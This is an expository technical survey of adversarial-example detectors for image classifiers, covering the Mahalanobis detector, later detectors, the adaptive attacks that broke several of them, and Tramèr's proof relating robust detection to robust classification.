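If adversarial images are improbable, a detector of improbable inputs should catch them along with other strange inputs, such as photographs of objects absent from the classifier's training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* by using one score to detect both kinds of input. Researchers call their method the Mahalanobis detector, after the distance it computes, and still compare new methods with it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) explains the detector using the usual premise that adversarial perturbations typically push images away from the natural data manifold.

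### A distance counted in standard deviations

Kernel density weights steps through the hidden layer equally in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance divides each step by the standard deviation of natural images in that direction, as whitening does for principal components.

Let $f(x)$ be the activations of one layer. The defender computes the mean $\mu_c$ of these activations for the training images of each class $c$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how images vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

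$$D(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

If each class followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, a large distance would mean a low density.

Suppose a layer has two units. Cats have mean activations (0, 0) and dogs (10, 0), and both classes have a standard deviation of 2 along the first unit and 0.1 along the second. An activation that differs from the cats' mean by 1 along the first unit has a squared distance of $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$. The same difference along the second unit gives $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$. If the classes are Gaussian, about 95% of natural images would have a squared distance below 6.

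An attack that makes the classifier label a cat as a dog has to push the first activation past 5. If the attack moves that activation to 5.5 and also shifts the second activation by 0.3, the squared distance to the dogs is $5.1 + 9 = 14.1$, and a detector with a threshold of 6 flags the image. The shift in the second activation doesn't help change the label, and without it the squared distance is only 5.1, so the detector accepts the image.

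Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before measuring the distance, they move the image a small step towards the nearest class:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x D(x)).$$

This is a fast-gradient step taken by the defender, which they found separates natural from unfamiliar images more clearly. They also compute a distance at several layers and combine the distances by logistic regression. Fitting the Gaussians requires only natural images, but fitting the regression requires examples of what it should detect.

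### Results on the two tasks

To test unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers from SVHN to a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. A detector using the distance in the final hidden layer flagged 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for one using only the classifier's highest probability. With both refinements, the distance-based detector flagged 96.4%.

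These figures come from detectors tuned on a sample of house numbers. When tuned on fast-gradient images instead, the detector caught 75.8% of house numbers. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same change lowered the rate from 91.9% to 41.9%. Detection rates fell less for other unfamiliar datasets, but adversarial images were sometimes a poor stand-in for unfamiliar ones, which would be odd if both kinds of image were abnormal in the same way.

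For adversarial images, the closest competing method was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The table gives AUCs for a residual network on CIFAR-10. For the right-hand columns, the regression was trained only on fast-gradient images.

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | LID, trained on fast gradient only | Mahalanobis, trained on fast gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
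| Basic iterative | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

Detection transferred well to Carlini and Wagner's attack but less well to DeepFool. Some of the perturbations were large. The fast-gradient attack changed each value by 0.25. That is 64 brightness levels if values run from 0 to 1, or perhaps 15 if the inputs had been rescaled to unit variance, as is common. None of these attackers knew about the detector.

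Lee and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. The attacker searched for any image whose activations lay as close as possible to the mean of a chosen class, rather than disguising a natural image. The resulting images looked like random noise, and the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The detector still separated them from test images better than the other detectors it was compared with, and Lee and colleagues concluded that it was robust to such attacks.

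They found the defender's small step especially useful here, which suggests why the attack failed. The attacker minimised the distance before that step. Once the distance is at a minimum, a further step of fixed size can only increase it, whereas a natural image usually moves closer to its class. An attacker who minimised the distance after the step might have avoided this difference.

### Directions that hardly affect the label

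The argument for using Gaussians came from the classifier itself. Expanding the squared distance to class $c$ gives

$$f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $f$, like the final layer of a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues therefore inferred that a trained network's features might be Gaussian. Labelling each image by its nearest class mean gave 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the softmax output.

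The match doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian, because other distributions lead to the same probabilities. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) investigated why the detector works even though they considered the shared covariance implausible. In a small MNIST network with two final features, the classes spread outward from the centre in different directions, so no single covariance described them all.

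The 512 principal components of a CIFAR-10 network's final features were split into the first 9 and the other 503. A classifier using only the first 9 was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. A classifier using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. But the other 503 were better for detecting images of house numbers. Distance along them had an AUC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the first 9 and 93.9% for all 512.

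They also replaced the class Gaussians with a single Gaussian for all training images. With the refinements included, this version had an AUC of 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 residual network, compared with 95.9% for the original. Ignoring class information hurt detection more in some cases, such as against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where the AUC fell from 85.3% to 73.5%.

So most of the detector's success comes from directions like the second unit in the example above. Li and Li had observed that adversarial images have unusual coefficients on the last principal components of a hidden layer, and Kamoi and Kobayashi described the score as a powerful variant of a method based on that observation. But Li and Li had rejected those components as too easy for an attacker to manipulate. The same worry applies to the Mahalanobis detector, at least where it relies on those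 components.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that adding ODIN, a score based on the classifier's softmax output, improved detection of unfamiliar images in most cases, but that the combination was less reliable for adversarial images when the attack was new. They reasoned that attacks directly manipulate the classifier's confidence, while unfamiliar images affect it only incidentally.

### Adding the distance to the attack

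The score is differentiable, so an attacker can minimise it along with the usual loss. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, first tested the detector on images that had not been optimised to lower the score. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, at a 5% false positive rate, it flagged 98% of photographs of familiar objects slightly altered by an ordinary iterative attack, but only 70% of photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen.

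Borji then studied an unusual attack that changes an image so much that people no longer recognise it, while the classifier still labels it correctly. Five volunteers recognised 9% of such images at an L2 distance of about 12. The detector initially flagged all of them. After the attacker added a small multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the loss, it flagged none, although the changes were as large as before and at least 99% of the images kept their label. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also flagged none.

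The result shows that a drastic change to the pixels can leave the activations at a normal distance from a class mean. It doesn't measure how often ordinary adversarial images evade detection, because this attacker doesn't have to cross a decision boundary.

An attack on the Mahalanobis detector in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) had less success with ordinary adversarial images. The attack treated the detector's alarm as an extra class, and turned 25.7% of detected images into undetected ones that still fooled the classifier. The paper noted that it is difficult to combine an attack on the network with one on the detector, so a better combination might raise that figure.

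### Three signals at once

Gursoy and Mansard (2026) proposed *TriScore*, a detector that combines three signals. They reasoned that an attack may leave one signal looking normal but is less likely to leave all three that way. The first signal summarises the size of the logits after subtracting each class's average. The second estimates the smallest change in the late-layer features that would erase the leading class's advantage. The third measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. TriScore gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for a given image, and needs only natural images for calibration.

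They compared TriScore with 15 other detectors on four ImageNet networks. Against ten attacks that targeted only the classifier, TriScore's average AUC was between 62% and 72%, the highest on every network. Three detectors based on hidden-layer features were better at recognising unfamiliar images, with average AUCs of 83% to 87%, but they scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower on adversarial images, compared with a drop of 17 points for TriScore. For these three, being better at recognising unfamiliar images did not mean being better at detecting adversarial ones. The comparison did not include the Mahalanobis detector.

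Although TriScore performed best, it flagged only 6% to 13% of the images from the ten attacks with the threshold fixed at a 5% false positive rate.

Gursoy and Mansard then gave an attacker full knowledge of TriScore. In each of 40 steps, the attack raised the classifier's loss and lowered the detector's score, changing each colour value by at most 4/255. They scaled the two gradients to the same length so a single weight controlled the balance between them. The table gives the share of images that were both misclassified and unflagged at a 5% false positive rate, for six weights on evading TriScore. At a weight of 0, the attack targets only the classifier.

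| Network | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the evasion weight that worked best against each network, the attacker succeeded on 86% to 99% of images. Swin-T, which had looked safest when the attacker ignored the detector, was the easiest to attack. The results at the highest weights show that testing a single setting can be misleading. At a weight of 2, TriScore would have seemed to stop most attacks by a fully informed attacker, but only because the attack weighted evasion too heavily.

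The attack with a weight of 0 was much easier to detect than the ten standard attacks, perhaps because it kept raising the loss for all 40 steps. Several simpler scores missed at least 99% of the images made to evade TriScore, although the attack had not targeted those scores. Gursoy and Mansard stated that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

### Images that nobody chose for their score

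A photograph of an unknown object may get a low score, but only by chance. If such photographs have distribution $Q$, and the detector flags scores of at least $\tau$, its miss rate is

$$P_{x \sim Q}\big[s(x) < \tau\big],$$

which a defender can estimate from a sample. For an attacker who starts from a natural image $x$ with distribution $P$, the success rate is

$$P_{x \sim P}\big[\text{some misclassified } x' \text{ near } x \text{ has } s(x') < \tau\big].$$

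Whether a detector stops an attacker depends on the lowest distance score the attacker can reach, not on a typical score. A detector could flag 99.9% of the misclassified images near every photograph and still fail every time if the attacker can always find one it misses.

Adversarial images differ from other unfamiliar images in how someone selects them, so pictures of unfamiliar objects can be adversarial too. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested ten strong detectors by searching for the unfamiliar images each one handled worst. Every detector did notably worse under more than one kind of search. Some detectors trained to resist small pixel changes were vulnerable to geometric transformations instead.

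*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that slight changes to familiar and unfamiliar images can fool leading detectors without changing what the images show. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) did the same for scores including the Mahalanobis distance. It moved images across the threshold in either direction, so an attacker can also create false alarms. The relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant, held up better than the other scores, and combining detectors also helped.

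A defender can do part of the attacker's search in advance. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that perturbs each input to find the lowest confidence score nearby, because familiar images' scores fall less than unfamiliar ones'. The Mahalanobis detector instead takes a small step that raises confidence. In Gursoy and Mansard's comparison, the 2025 method had average AUCs of 59% to 71% against attacks that did not target it.

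Training can help too, but making the classifier robust is not enough. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with two classes and two regions of outliers on a plane, arranged so that perfect robust classification and detection are both possible. Its experiments suggest that robust detection requires training on attacked versions of both the familiar data and the outliers. Chen and colleagues had trained on both and reported a 58.4% improvement in AUC on CIFAR-10. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) argues that such training takes a lot of computation and gives up the main convenience of these detectors, that a defender can add them to an existing classifier.

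## Detectors that had passed their authors' own adaptive tests

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in 2017. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were also much less effective than reported against an attacker who didn't know about them. One of the ten blurred each image by averaging 3-by-3 blocks of pixels, which undid 80% of ordinary attacks on MNIST. But this averaging is equivalent to another convolutional layer, so an attacker can treat the blur and the classifier as a single network, and attacking that network took no extra distortion. The counts above understate the benefit of dropout, which Carlini and Wagner estimated made attacks on CIFAR-10 nearly five times harder.

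Carlini and Wagner also gave advice on testing, and remarked that most of the papers had followed none of it. They recommended that designers use strong iterative attacks, show that an attacker who knows the detector still fails, and test on more than MNIST. Designers should also report both error rates, ideally the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and release their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the code was unavailable even on request.

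Researchers increasingly followed the advice to test defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Five of these defences include a detector, and most of the thirteen had withstood their designers' own adaptive attacks. The new attacks broke or substantially weakened every one, and twelve of the thirteen groups of designers replied and confirmed the results.

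### How much of its lead a label loses to noise

One of the five is a statistical test by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*. They conjectured that common attacks produce fragile perturbations that fit one exact image, so that adding random noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class. In one of their measurements, the distance from an adversarial image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image, so noise should bring back the original class.

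Let $y$ be the label the classifier assigned and $i$ any other class. The lead of $y$ over $i$ is $L_i(x) = Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i$, and the test measures how much of that lead noise $\eta$ removes on average:

$$T_i(x) = L_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[L_i(x+\eta)].$$

The detector standardises this number using natural images and flags $x$ if the result exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, it caught 99.1% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%.

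Roth and colleagues described this as detecting a white-box attack, but the attacker knew only the classifier. In their review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector, and use "white box" only for the first. Readers who assume the term also covers the detector will think many published detection rates are stronger results than they are.

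Roth and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. At each step it averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, the method that had worked against dropout. Detection on the same network fell to 71.4% at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker who knows about the defence cannot evade it, although more than a quarter of the attacks in their test went undetected.

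A made-up example shows why this attack was too weak. Suppose the detector flags any image whose lead drops by more than 3 under noise. Noise reduces a natural image's lead from 12 to 11, so the image passes. An attack that stops just past the boundary gives the wrong label a lead of 0.5. Noise turns that lead into a deficit of 5, a drop of 5.5, so the detector flags the image. An attack that averages its objective over noise keeps increasing the lead, say to 40, and noise reduces it to 30. The wrong label survives the noise, but its lead is now so large that it drops by 10, and the detector still flags the image.

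What the attacker needs is a wrong label with an ordinary lead. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an $x'$ near the original that minimises

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged this new objective over noisy copies, keeping the size limit at 8/255. The detector caught none of the resulting images, so it flagged them less often than it flags natural images.

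Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack. They computed the average logits of natural images of each class, with and without noise, and adjusted each adversarial image so that its logits moved towards both averages. At a 5% false positive rate, the test caught at most 2.2% of these images. With the same noise, it caught 99.9% of ordinary high-confidence adversarial images and 49% of those from an attack that averaged its loss over noise.

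### Imitating a natural input's features

Both attacks make an input's activations resemble those of natural images, rather than only aiming for a label. Sabour and colleagues had done this before most of these detectors existed. The attacker doesn't need to know which score the defender computes from the activations, or to find a good gradient for it.

The match is never exact, and it covers only the quantities the attacker chose to match. Roth and colleagues' test depends on the logits at the image and at many points around it. That is probably why copying only the logits of $x_t$ itself left 17% of the images detectable, while matching the logits under noise made those undetectable too. A detector that examines the pixels directly could still flag an image with ordinary activations.

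Feature matching also defeated a far more complicated design from 2019, a classifier that scores each class by how well a generative model can reconstruct the image. It combined three networks and four scoring terms with random sampling, and rejected inputs whose class probabilities were unusual for the assigned label. The CIFAR-10 version, however, worked on features from part of an ordinary classifier rather than on pixels. Tramèr and colleagues matched these features to those of a natural image from another class, ignored the rest of the defense, and succeeded every time.

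Classifiers trained on adversarial images may resist this attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that these classifiers' logits are hard to match to those of another class, but leave open how well the noise test would work with such a classifier.

### Too fragile or too secure

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector designed to put the attacker in a dilemma. It uses two properties of natural images that seem to conflict: random noise rarely changes an image's label, but an attack can change it in a few gradient steps.

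Both can be true because images have so many dimensions. An ImageNet classifier receives about 150,000 colour values per image. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value moves the image by about 39 in L2 distance, but by only about 0.1 along any one direction. If a flat decision boundary is 0.5 away, noise would have to push the image five standard deviations in that direction to cross it, which almost never happens. An attack that moves the image straight towards the boundary can reach it by changing each colour value by roughly 0.001.

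The detector adds noise to an image and measures how much the class probabilities change. It then attacks the image and counts the gradient steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class and to leave the current one. If any of the three numbers is too large, it flags the image. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary should fail the noise test, and one pushed far enough past it to pass that test should need too many steps to cross back. Against an attacker unaware of the detector and limited to changes of 0.03, it caught at least 97.6% of adversarial ImageNet images at a 5% false positive rate.

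For their adaptive attack, Yu and colleagues added up four losses: one for the wrong label, one for stability under noise and one for each of the two step counts. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per colour value, or about 25 brightness levels, which people can often see. In the worst case, the detector caught 49% of adversarial ImageNet images at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26% at a rate of 10%. That is not much use in practice, but an earlier detector that they attacked in the same way caught almost none.

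They took the results as evidence of a fundamental trade-off, since the attacker seemed able to pass either test only by failing the other. When the attack used small steps, the noise test caught 59% of its images and the test that counts steps to a random class caught 21%. With large steps, these figures were 7% and 72%.

A search that handles four goals badly would produce the same pattern, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this had happened. Only the loss for the wrong label had its own weight. The search code also skipped the usual step of taking the gradient's sign, so the length of each move depended on the size of the gradient, which can be below 0.00001 when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when it isn't. The detector also left out the sign, so its step count depended on the steepness of the loss as well as the distance to the boundary. Yu and colleagues told them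 the omission was deliberate, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with the sign.

The flat-boundary picture gives another reason to doubt the trade-off. An image 0.5 beyond the boundary is just as stable under noise, and just as few steps from a change of label, as an image 0.5 in front of it. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images directly. They made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ with 100 ordinary attack steps and then searched the straight line between it and the original:

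$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x.$$

If $x_\alpha$ passes the noise test but takes too many steps to move back out of the wrong class, it is too deep in that class and $\alpha$ should decrease. If it fails the noise test but passes the step count, $\alpha$ should increase. Binary search narrows the range, and if a point fails both tests, the search restarts with a new $x'$. (The paper's description of the search updates the wrong end of the range each time, but it correctly explains which way to move $\alpha$.) This method doesn't require balancing a combined loss, and when the search fails, it is easy to see why.

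The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. Some successes needed an $\alpha$ below 0.0001. With changes limited to 0.1, an $\alpha$ that small alters no colour value by more than 0.00001. An ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels can't record such a small change, so a few of these images may exist only as unrounded numbers inside a program.

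### Attacks that optimised the wrong quantity

The other two detectors had passed because of smaller mistakes in the attacks. One, which protects speech recognition, transcribes the opening part of a recording and flags the recording if the result differs from the opening of the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks. One was nearly right, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. As with the attack on local intrinsic dimensionality, this was a sign that the search had gone wrong.

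Tramèr and colleagues chose a false phrase and altered the recording so that the whole would be transcribed as that phrase and the opening part as the start of it. Aiming the opening at the start of the current transcript would have made the two goals conflict, because midway through the search that transcript doesn't yet match the chosen phrase. Their attack always worked. The largest change to a recording had a median size of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

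The last detector impressed them most, and they at first expected it to withstand attack. It has a separate network for each class, trained on adversarial images to recognise real members of that class. After an ordinary classifier assigns a label, the network for that label accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the networks for all the wrong classes. Only the network for the assigned label decides whether the image is accepted, so the attack could end up raising the score of a network that had no effect on the result.

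Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class in advance, raised the score of that class's network only, and repeated this for every possible target. At a 5% false positive rate, this attack reduced the share of images on which the defence held from 30% to 11%. For a second version, which drops the classifier and lets the class networks choose the label, the share fell from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered that share by only another percentage point, so unlike the other four, this detector kept some of its robustness.

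### Wasted perturbation

All these attacks have to fool a classifier and a detector at once, usually by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explained why this often fails. The sum still falls when the attacker makes further progress on a goal already met. The attacker may therefore use up the permitted change making an image look more innocent to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. Gursoy and Mansard's attack on TriScore probably suffered from it at its highest weights.

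Their simpler remedy is to work on one goal at a time. Each step follows the classifier's gradient if the classifier does not yet give the answer the attacker wants, and the detector's gradient if it does. No step is wasted on a goal already met, but a step towards one goal can undo progress on the other.

The second remedy removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. Suppose an image has two pixels. The direction that best fools the classifier is $a = (2, 1)$, and the one that best evades the detector is $b = (-20, 10)$, which is longer because the detector's loss is steeper. The attack subtracts from $a$ its component along $b$:

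$$a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b = (2,1) + 0.06\,(-20,10) = (0.8,\, 1.6).$$

The table shows the effect of three possible steps. Each effect is the dot product of the step with $a$ or $b$, and a positive number means progress. Attacks usually rescale their steps, so the signs matter more than the sizes.

| Step | Direction | Against the classifier | Against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both, $a + b$ | (−18, 11) | −25 | 470 |
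| Classifier only, $a$ | (2, 1) | 5 | −30 |
| Classifier, component along $b$ removed | (0.8, 1.6) | 3.2 | 0 |

The sum makes the classifier more sure of the true label, because the detector's steeper loss dominates. Following $a$ alone helps against the classifier but makes the image more suspicious. The third step gives up about a third of the progress against the classifier and, for small moves, leaves the detector's score where it was. The length of $b$ has no effect on it, so the attacker has no weight to tune. (The formula in the paper, read in the usual notation, projects the wrong one of the two gradients, but the text makes the intention clear.)

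Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken.

The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier during training, in the form of small patterns that trigger each label. Attacks should find these weaknesses first, and the detector looks for the activations they cause, so the defence does not depend on adversarial images being unnatural.

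Dense Layer Analysis assumes that natural and adversarial images activate a network's fully connected layers differently, and trains a second network to tell the patterns apart.

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector relies on the assumption that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary. It compares the original classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. The second classifier has slightly different boundaries, so the two should disagree more about adversarial images than about natural ones.

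The fourth detector comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. It is based on the assumption that a perturbation disturbs how each pixel's value depends on its neighbours', and it summarises that dependence in statistics called SPAM features. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt this detector with a small neural network in place of the original ensemble of classifiers, so their result applies to the features more than to the exact published system.

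The table shows how often the better of the two new attacks both produced a randomly chosen wrong label and passed the detector. The limits 0.01 and 0.031 correspond to about 2.5 and 8 brightness levels per colour value. The false positive rate is 5% except in the right-hand column.

| Detector | Earlier attacks, 0.01 | New attack, 0.01 | New attack, 0.031 | New attack, 0.031, half of natural images rejected |
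|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM features | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger perturbation limit, all four classifiers had 0% accuracy and the detectors caught 0% of the attacks. Even if set to reject half of all natural images, the detectors would have missed most of the attacks. The honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis teams checked the attack images and confirmed that they worked.

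Removing the shared component doesn't always improve the attack. Against Dense Layer Analysis at 0.01, the attack that does so succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the simpler version, possibly because a step along either gradient helps with both goals when the two agree, and the subtraction removes this benefit.

### How far a break generalises

A successful attack finds images, within a stated distance of natural ones, that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The detector therefore fails at that distance, and not all adversarial images have the property it looks for, such as fragility under noise. The images may still be improbable, even though the detector's score doesn't mark them as such.

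It also does not settle what happens at smaller distances. Dense Layer Analysis stopped no attacks at 0.031 but about one in six at 0.01. In the attack on Yu and colleagues' detector, the limit of 0.1 applied to the starting point $x'$. The final images were closer to the originals, but Tramèr and colleagues did not report how much closer.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether repairing the noise test would improve it. They trained a network on the logits of natural and adversarial images, with and without noise, including images from their own imitation attack. At a 5% false positive rate, the network caught 63% of new images from that attack, but only 1.7% of images from an attack on the network itself. They then alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it, and the final version caught 2.9%. They concluded that statistics of the logits cannot detect adversarial images.

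That is stronger evidence than a single break because it covers a series of detectors with the same inputs. It still doesn't cover other training methods or robust classifiers. Lapid and colleagues had more success with a similar remedy on detectors that receive the whole image, though their attacks had probably missed some images. A logit detector for CIFAR-10 receives only ten numbers per view of the image, and an attacker can copy those far more easily than every property of an image.

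Tramèr and colleagues claimed only that the designers' tests had not shown the thirteen defences to work, not that the ideas behind them were worthless. They also warned against using their attacks as a standard test, since for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The noise test, for example, had withstood an attack previously used against the dropout detector.

### Recent practice

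Detector papers from 2025 and 2026 follow the 2017 advice unevenly. The tests of SAEgis, GradID and Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues' speech detector used only attacks not designed to evade detection. Zhou and colleagues, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, and Gursoy and Mansard all attacked their own detectors using full knowledge of them. All seven papers reported tests on data other than MNIST, but seven are too few to estimate a rate for the field.

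The adaptive tests also differ in quality. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used one fixed weight for evading the detector, and so did Zhou and colleagues in the attack that hurt their detector most, so perturbation waste could have inflated both sets of results. Gursoy and Mansard's test was more convincing because they tried six weights and reported all the results. Few of the results use the 1% false positive rate that Carlini and Wagner suggested, and about 5% is more common.

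## The proof that robust detection implies robust classification

An attack on a detector may fail because its search was poor. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to judge a detector's claimed results without attacking it. If a detector stops every attack up to some distance, a defender can use it to build a classifier that labels attacked images correctly up to half that distance. Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so they can compare a new detector's results with the best classifiers' results at half the distance.

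### Two kinds of robust error

For a classifier $f$, the robust error at distance $\epsilon$ is the share of natural images that have a mislabelled image nearby:

$$R_\epsilon(f) = P_{(x,y)}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

The original counts as being within $\epsilon$ of itself. Robust accuracy is 100% minus this error.

The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one function $g$, which returns either a label or a rejection, $\bot$. Its robust error is

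$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(g) = P_{(x,y)}\big[g(x) \neq y, \text{ or some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } g(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\big].$$

Rejecting an altered image costs nothing, but rejecting the original is an error. Otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose $g$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$. To label an input $x'$, the new classifier first runs $g$ and returns its label if there is one. If $g$ rejects $x'$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for a point that $g$ accepts and returns $g$'s label for that point. If it finds none, it guesses.

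To see why this works, picture a circle of radius $\epsilon$ around a natural image $x$ on which $g$ is robust. Inside the circle, $g$ either gives the right label or rejects. The attacker moves $x$ to $x'$, at most halfway to the edge. A smaller circle of radius $\epsilon/2$ around $x'$ still contains $x$, which $g$ accepts, so the search always finds something. It may find another accepted point $z$ instead of $x$, but the triangle inequality gives

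$$d(x, z) \le d(x, x') + d(x', z) \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

So $z$ is also inside the large circle, and its label is correct. The classifier's robust error at $\epsilon/2$ is therefore no higher than the detector's at $\epsilon$. The classifier's accuracy on natural images doesn't fall, because it copies every label $g$ gives.

Suppose images are single numbers, with cats between 0 and 1 and dogs between 9 and 10. A detector that accepts only those two ranges is robust at distance 6, since an attacker has to move a cat by at least 8 to reach the dogs. The theorem implies that a classifier can be robust at distance 3. If an attacker moves a cat from 1 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 3 of that point, from 1 to 7, finds only the cat at 1, and outputs "cat". If the attacker could move the cat to 6, the search would run from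 3 to 9 and find a dog.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that only 000 and 111 are valid. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects one flipped bit but not two.

### From a classifier to a detector

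The reverse construction starts with a classifier $f$ that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. The detector rejects $x'$ if $f$ gives a different label to any point within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$, and otherwise returns $f(x')$.

The detector accepts a natural image on which $f$ is robust, because $f$ gives the same label to every point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker moves such an image $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ to $x'$, the midpoint between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. $f$ labels the midpoint correctly because it is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $x'$, then $f$ gives $x'$ the same label as the midpoint, so $f$ also classifies $x'$ correctly.

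In the example, a classifier with its boundary at 5 is robust at distance 3. If an attacker moves a cat from 1 to 7, the classifier labels it a dog. But the detector also checks the midpoint, 4, which the classifier labels a cat, so the detector rejects the image.

This direction reduces accuracy, because the detector rejects any natural image that is too close to the boundary. Its proof also requires midpoints between images, although Tramèr states the theorem for any measure of distance. Midpoints exist for L2 distance and for limits on the change per pixel. But if distance is the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in one pixel have no midpoint, and the proof fails.

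### What a slow classifier is worth

Neither search is practical for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, there are $9^{3072}$ images to check. Gradient descent is faster but can miss the image being sought, and an exact search may take time that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The theorems show that if one kind of robust system exists, so does the other, but they don't show that the second would be practical to run.

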